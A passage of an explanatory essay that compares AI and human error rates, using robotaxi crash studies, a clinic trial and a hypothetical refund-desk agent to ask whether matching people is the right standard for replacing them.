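Those error rates are very high, partly because the panel applied a strict standard. Most of the errors evidently did not stop patients from recovering. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than either error rate, because the panel judged both groups by the same standard.

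However, the physicians judged written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The study can't show whether an AI system by itself would do better than the clinicians, because a clinician made every decision. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might help more.

### Unequal records of crashes

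Robotaxis allow a more direct comparison because they do the same job as human drivers on the same streets. Researchers can calculate crashes per mile for both, but the crash records for robotaxis and human drivers don't cover the same kinds of crashes.

Drivers in the US generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even these crashes, for instance to avoid a higher insurance premium. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers.

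Robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, since 2021. Until June 2025, they had to include even trivial damage, such as a scrape to a car's underside as it turned into a parking lot. NHTSA collected the reports mainly to find defects. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or compliance may be accurate but unsuitable for comparing performance.

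A refund desk could easily create the same imbalance. If its software logs every correction to the AI agent's decisions, but the desk learns of a clerk's mistake only when a customer complains, the agent may look worse than the clerks even if it makes fewer mistakes.

### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the two records comparable. They started with 977 separate incidents that robotaxi companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, involved a person driving the robotaxi or were not really crashes, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

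The three researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to the car's expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total.

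Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison of crash rates. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. The result depends greatly on which crashes count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported driverless crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
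| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row is the study's main result. The first row shows the result of comparing the robotaxi reports directly with police records, as if both used the same definition of a crash.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would have reported is subjective, but the researchers would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Its rate would match the human rate only if 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes the researchers excluded were in fact reportable. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest.

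The results differ by city:

| | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The overall figure could also mislead, because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than people did. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to about 3.84, but Waymo's rate is still 67% lower than that.

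Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects to the amount of data cleaning and to the unequal size of the two datasets, as the human one covers 222 billion miles. Without the cleaning, the comparison would count minor robotaxi scrapes but only those human crashes serious enough for a police report. The unequal size matters little, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller dataset. With 64 Waymo crashes, the margin of error puts Waymo's crash rate between 25% and 40% of the human rate.

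### How a correction moves the result

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026:

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo bases its benchmark for injuries on police reports, then raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, people don't report.

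The data to December 2025 show how much this matters. Waymo then gave its injury-crash rate as 0.71 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.90. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain the other 68%, so the calculation is:

recorded human rate = 3.90 × 0.68 = 2.65

reduction with the correction = 1 − 0.71 / 3.90 = 82%

reduction without it = 1 − 0.71 / 2.65 = 73%

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for nine percentage points of Waymo's advantage. Even if people reported every injury crash, Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the estimate. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks use no correction and also show large reductions.

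The choice of streets can affect a human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. In San Francisco, Waymo's current human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is about 4.56, still 3.6 times theirs. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, removing the correction makes the two studies' benchmarks almost equal.

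Much of the San Francisco gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used a wide urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better suited to comparing drivers on the same streets, but it relies on more modelling. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 76% below the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90% below it on Waymo's own figures.

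The two studies also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Waymo includes every crash in which anyone reports an injury. Teoh and colleagues generally left out a crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene, since people often don't report such crashes to the police. Their overall injury rate for Waymo was 0.28 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's own figure. Their rate for human drivers, 1.49, was also lower than the one Waymo used. They found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's.

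Since June 2025, federal rules have required companies to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves a single vehicle or involves the robotaxi striking something. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped comparing property-damage crashes with human ones because no human record follows the same rule. A fall in reported robotaxi crashes after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

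### Types of crash

Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) included them by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. It used an AI model to classify companies' crash descriptions and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports.

Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large), and so did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). The turning result is less certain because a check that did not use the AI's classifications failed to confirm it in some versions of the analysis.

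In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests that robotaxis seldom caused these crashes, unless the way they braked made other drivers more likely to hit them. None of these results shows whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people.

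Other apparent differences came from the way companies run their fleets. Analysts often treat a towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, but a company may tow a robotaxi because a small knock has disturbed its sensors. In the full set of reports, 791 crashes ended with a tow for the robotaxi alone, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no driverless reversing crash was serious enough to include.

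Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap.

According to the companies' structured data on which part of each vehicle was hit, the robotaxi struck the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes. The AI model, which read only the companies' written accounts, identified seven of them. Jang had told it to consider only the physical contact and ignore blame, but it still tended to follow the company's framing. An AI model used in an audit may be biased in the same way if it reads a clerk's or an agent's explanation of a decision they made.

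### Critics' objections

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety, and noted that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo replied that it publishes data on crashes and their locations. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee could think of no obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding, but he agreed that more outside analysis would be better. The IIHS study has since provided some outside analysis, though it still relies on Waymo's mileage data.

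Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both comparisons exclude motorways from the human figures, which partly addresses this. But they don't fully match speed limits, weather or time of day, so they can't show how Waymo would perform on a fast rural road or in snow.

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, or 0.58 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 1.49. Teoh and colleagues suggest that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit of robotaxis, unless the empty cars add so much traffic that they cause more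 crashes overall.

It is also hard to decide what to compare with the baseline. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety figures should include information about that help. The crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and their remote staff together, much as a refund desk's error rate reflects its supervisors' corrections. Waymo also updates its software often, so a record covering several years may not describe the current version. Koopman suggests restarting the count after a major update.

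The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Waymo's rate looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles or so, but two crashes are almost no evidence of which is safer. At the human rate, about 1.6 deaths would be expected in 127 million miles, and the chance of at least two would be about 47%. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles.

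Comparisons can go wrong when the numbers are small and the definitions don't match, as a dispute in New York shows. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported on a study that compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's for-hire drivers. The study put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the drivers' rate. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and in how the city defined such crashes.

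The comparison included three Waymo crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) explains that in one of them, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars. Without that crash, the ratio would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, but leaving it out would be fair only if the researchers also left out similar crashes among the for-hire drivers. City Journal adds that professional drivers face stricter crash-reporting rules than other motorists, so even two groups of human drivers may not have comparable records.

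## Whether matching people is the right standard

Once an organisation has measured how often its people are wrong, it still has to decide how good an agent must be to replace them. A common answer is parity, meaning that the agent may take over once its error rate is no higher than theirs. The reasoning is short:

1. The harm from a way of deciding depends on how many wrong decisions it produces.
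2. The agent produces no more wrong decisions than the people do.
3. So replacing the people with the agent does no extra harm.

A measured human baseline can establish the second step, but the first depends on the assumptions that the agent's errors are as harmful as people's and spread in the same way, that the people would not have improved, and that customers can contest the agent's wrong decisions as easily as a person's.

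### The cost of waiting

The best argument for parity is that a stricter standard keeps the worse decision-maker in place for longer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the lives that would be lost by delaying driverless cars. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in the US in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long term, and usually in the short term too.

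The model assumes that the cars improve by driving, so delaying their release also slows their progress. That may be less true than it seemed in 2017, because a large improvement evidently did not require mass sales. Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, yet the US and China together had only 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

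Kalra didn't recommend merely matching human drivers either. She feared that public anger over a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

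The same reasoning applies to refunds. If the clerks make 590 errors a month and an agent would make 500, waiting a year for a better agent means 1,080 avoidable errors. The retailer could usually install the first agent now and upgrade it later. Waiting makes sense only if the first agent poses a risk that its average error rate doesn't reflect.

### Slips and disasters

An error that someone catches in time does little harm, but an error rate may count it the same as one that nobody catches. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, started a useful argument about this by attributing the slow progress of self-driving cars to the difference between average and worst-case performance. A model can score well on AI benchmarks by being right most of the time, but a driver must avoid even one fatal mistake.

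The US has about one road death per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. For comparison, the post cited a project on worst-case performance whose text-generating models failed about three times in 100,000.

One reader replied that drivers make many small decisions, not 100 life-or-death ones a mile, and can correct most bad decisions with the next one. The arithmetic supports this objection. A driver who makes 100 decisions a mile, gets one wrong, and recovers from all but one in 100 million of those mistakes would have the same death rate as in the post, but would be right on only 99% of decisions.

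Other readers gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars, and to institutions whose safeguards stop one person's mistake from becoming a catastrophe. Another reader replied that this doesn't change the choice, because if people are more reliable with those safeguards and an AI system can't use them, people are still the better option.

Driverless cars have improved greatly since 2022, but the replies still matter for other work. One reader observed that everyday jobs have evolved around people's mistakes. For example, a refund system might block any payment larger than the original price because clerks mistype amounts. That check doesn't help with an agent that never mistypes but believes an email a customer has forged to look like it came from head office. Even if the agent and the clerks have the same error rate, the agent may lose the retailer more money because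 the existing checks catch fewer of its errors.

Current models also do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

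Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for AI, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on a set of questions about values, people gave matching answers to reworded versions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. Such consistency has a drawback at a refund desk, because an agent that treats similar claims alike will get all of them wrong if it gets one wrong.

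### Errors that arrive together

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 claims a month, and its clerks get about 590 of them wrong every month. The agent gets 300 wrong in most months. But in one month in ten, something such as a faulty software update goes wrong, and it makes about 3,200 errors. Its monthly average is

0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 3,200 = 590

which is the same as the clerks'. If the bad months occur independently of one another, the possible years look like this:

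| Bad months in the year | Chance | Agent's errors | Clerks' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 3,600 | 7,080 |
| One | 38% | 6,500 | 7,080 |
| Two | 23% | 9,400 | 7,080 |
| Three or more | 11% | 12,300 or more | 7,080 |

The agent makes fewer errors than the clerks in about two years out of three. In the other years, it makes many more.

This matters only if 3,200 errors at once do more harm than the same number spread over several months. They often will, because the people who correct mistakes have limited time. Suppose half the errors are false denials, every wrongly refused customer complains, and the complaints team can resolve 400 cases a month. The clerks' mistakes produce 295 complaints a month, which the team can handle. A bad month for the agent produces 1,600, and the team would need almost five normal months to clear the 1,200 left over.

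A shadow run will probably miss the problem. If it covers one month of claims, it has a 90% chance of falling in a good month, when the agent appears to make about half as many errors as the clerks. It would need to cover 29 months to have a 95% chance of including a bad one. Even then, it could not include the effects of a future software update.

Using two agents from different companies may not help much, since AI models share many of their errors. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with people's in psychology experiments and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well or badly on the same experiments. Clerks can fail together too, as Alaska's caseworkers did when the state misapplied a waiver, so the retailer should also check its records of clerks' decisions for bad months.

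Errors with a single cause are at least easier to undo. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examined 247 students on programming exercises, with no staff in the room and no human review before it recorded the grades. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 results, and 13 of them came from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student.

If the retailer could find and reverse 90% of the errors from a bad month, the agent would average about 302 lasting errors a month, roughly half the clerks' number. The clerks' scattered mistakes are much harder to find, because someone would have to review the claims one by one. But a clinic can't reverse a dangerous prescription after the patient has taken it, so concentrated errors remain a serious risk for such decisions.

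An agent's errors can also be concentrated in one group of customers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people writing in a second language. An agent that is wrong on 32% of their claims and 3% of everyone else's makes 590 errors, the same number as the clerks. If the clerks are wrong on 5.9% of claims in both groups, replacing them with the agent makes errors more than five times as common for second-language customers and roughly halves them for everyone else.

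### A baseline that could improve

Parity compares the agent with people as they performed when someone measured them. Suppose the retailer could reduce its clerks' errors from 590 a month to 400 by rewriting one paragraph of its policy to make the rule on opened goods clearer. An agent that makes 500 errors a month would do better than the clerks do now, but worse than they would under the clearer rule.

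The baseline may change a lot over a longer period. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British Department for Transport consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, cites a target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If the country meets the target and people travel as far as before, a car only as safe as the 2022 to 2024 average would be almost three times as dangerous as the average car in 2035.

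Agents will probably improve too, so the retailer should compare what each option could realistically achieve by the same date. It should also consider how hard the change would be to reverse. Once the clerks have left, the retailer can't easily go back to them or measure their error rate again.

### Appeals and responsibility

Customers can contest an agent's decision as easily as a clerk's only if the agent leaves a usable record and someone else reviews the decision. The teaching assistants in *Explain Your Code* settled appeals by reading the exam transcript and the student's code. An agent that keeps a full record may be easier to challenge than a clerk who writes only "not eligible". But if the retailer sends the appeal to another copy of the same agent, the copy will probably repeat the mistake.

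Customers also need to know who is responsible for a mistake. This is a common reason for holding AI to a stricter standard, but the law can address part of this concern directly. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one organisation responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. According to Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?*, the person in the driving seat is generally not responsible for the driving while the self-driving feature is on.

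Responsibility may still be divided. Mondaq gives the example of an automated lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would probably ask whether the driving system malfunctioned and why the fleet operator let the lorry leave. A retailer that buys an agent should likewise settle in advance whether it or the supplier pays for a bad month.

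### The careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act* uses an idealised driver as its standard rather than the measured average. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards:

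- a competent and careful driver
- a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat overall

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

The choice matters because a few bad drivers can raise the average considerably. Suppose careful drivers crash once per million miles, and drunk or distracted ones crash ten times as often and drive 5% of the miles. The average is then

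0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles

A driverless car with a rate of 1.2 is 17% safer than the average and 20% more dangerous than a careful driver. It would not meet the Act's first aim, but could still meet the second if it replaced a typical mix of drivers.

The result would be different if the car replaced only some drivers. Readers of *Humans are very reliable agents* pointed out that robotaxis first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober, but that cheaper rides may also replace drunk or tired drivers. With a rate of 1.2, the car would add crashes if it replaced sober taxi drivers and prevent many if it replaced drunk or tired drivers.

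The careful driver is also much harder to measure than the average one. The *Automated vehicles* consultation rejects a numerical target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to give clear evidence and police crash records are incomplete. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The Department for Transport therefore proposes to judge vehicles on their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

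The Department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be equally safe. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in Britain. A vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still have a rare, dangerous fault, so much will depend on the yearly monitoring that the Act also requires. The Department wants vehicles compared with human drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but it gives no crash rate for such drivers.

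In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. People in government workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one. The consultancy DG Cities found that a still higher standard could significantly increase support for self-driving vehicles. If a backlash could take safer cars off the road, as Kalra feared, even someone who cares only about saving lives has a reason to consider public discomfort, although it doesn't show that a car is dangerous.

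techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement from the technology trade body, supports the proposed standard as demanding and consistent with international rules. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, describe their law firm's case for stricter wording. The draft expects vehicles to "seek to minimise" risk, and the firm wants them to take active steps to do so. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

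### When people set too low a bar

A high human error rate doesn't make the same rate acceptable in an AI replacement. In the Nairobi clinics, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI advice. Few patients would trust an AI doctor just because its error rate was no higher.

New international rules for self-driving vehicles include both a comparison with people and an absolute standard. A vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), and its manufacturer must also show that the vehicle poses "no unreasonable risk". A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 with support from the US, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, AFP reports.

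The rules set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they rely on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single measure of performance. Regulators can therefore consider rare failures that an average would hide, but two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

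An absolute limit can do harm if it applies only to the agent. Suppose the retailer decides that no more than 4% of refund decisions should be wrong. The clerks are wrong on 8% and the agent on 5%. Rejecting the agent for missing the limit would leave customers with the clerks, who miss it by more. If the agent's errors are no worse in other ways, the retailer should use it for now and keep trying to get below 4%, for example by having a person check the most doubtful claims.

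The case for rejecting both the human and the AI is stronger when nobody has to make the decision. If neither doctors nor an AI system can read an optional screening test accurately enough to do more good than harm, the clinic should stop offering it.

### Whether a stricter test is a double standard

Some philosophers object that people demand things of AI that they never demand of one another. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan made this argument about transparency in a 2019 paper. They thought it unrealistic to expect an AI system to reveal its inner workings when people can't fully explain how their own minds reach decisions. They argued that AI systems should justify decisions as people do to one another, by giving reasons such as "the seal was broken". Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify asking for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

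There is a practical reason to agree with the reply. A manager who hears a clerk explain the policy on coats can guess fairly well how that clerk will treat shoes, because the manager has known many people and few of them would find the two very different. The same guess about an agent is much less reliable, so the manager has more reason to examine how the agent works or test it on shoes.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams that AI conducts by chat, makes a similar complaint about accuracy. It cites research on a British clinical exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. The paper rejects the assumption that human judgement is a reliable baseline and argues that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation.

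The same standard can still lead to different verdicts on people and AI. Suppose the retailer allows more than 1,000 errors in at most one month in 50, whoever decides the claims. The clerks in the earlier example pass because they make about 590 errors every month, but the agent fails because it makes about 3,200 in one month in ten. The retailer has treated them equally, and the verdicts differ even though their average error rates are the same.

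Rejecting an agent only because it might sometimes be wrong would be a double standard if it passed this test, did no more harm than people in other ways, and made decisions that were as easy to challenge. Some people would still object to letting software send someone to prison, even if it made fewer errors than people do, because they believe a person should make that decision and answer for it.
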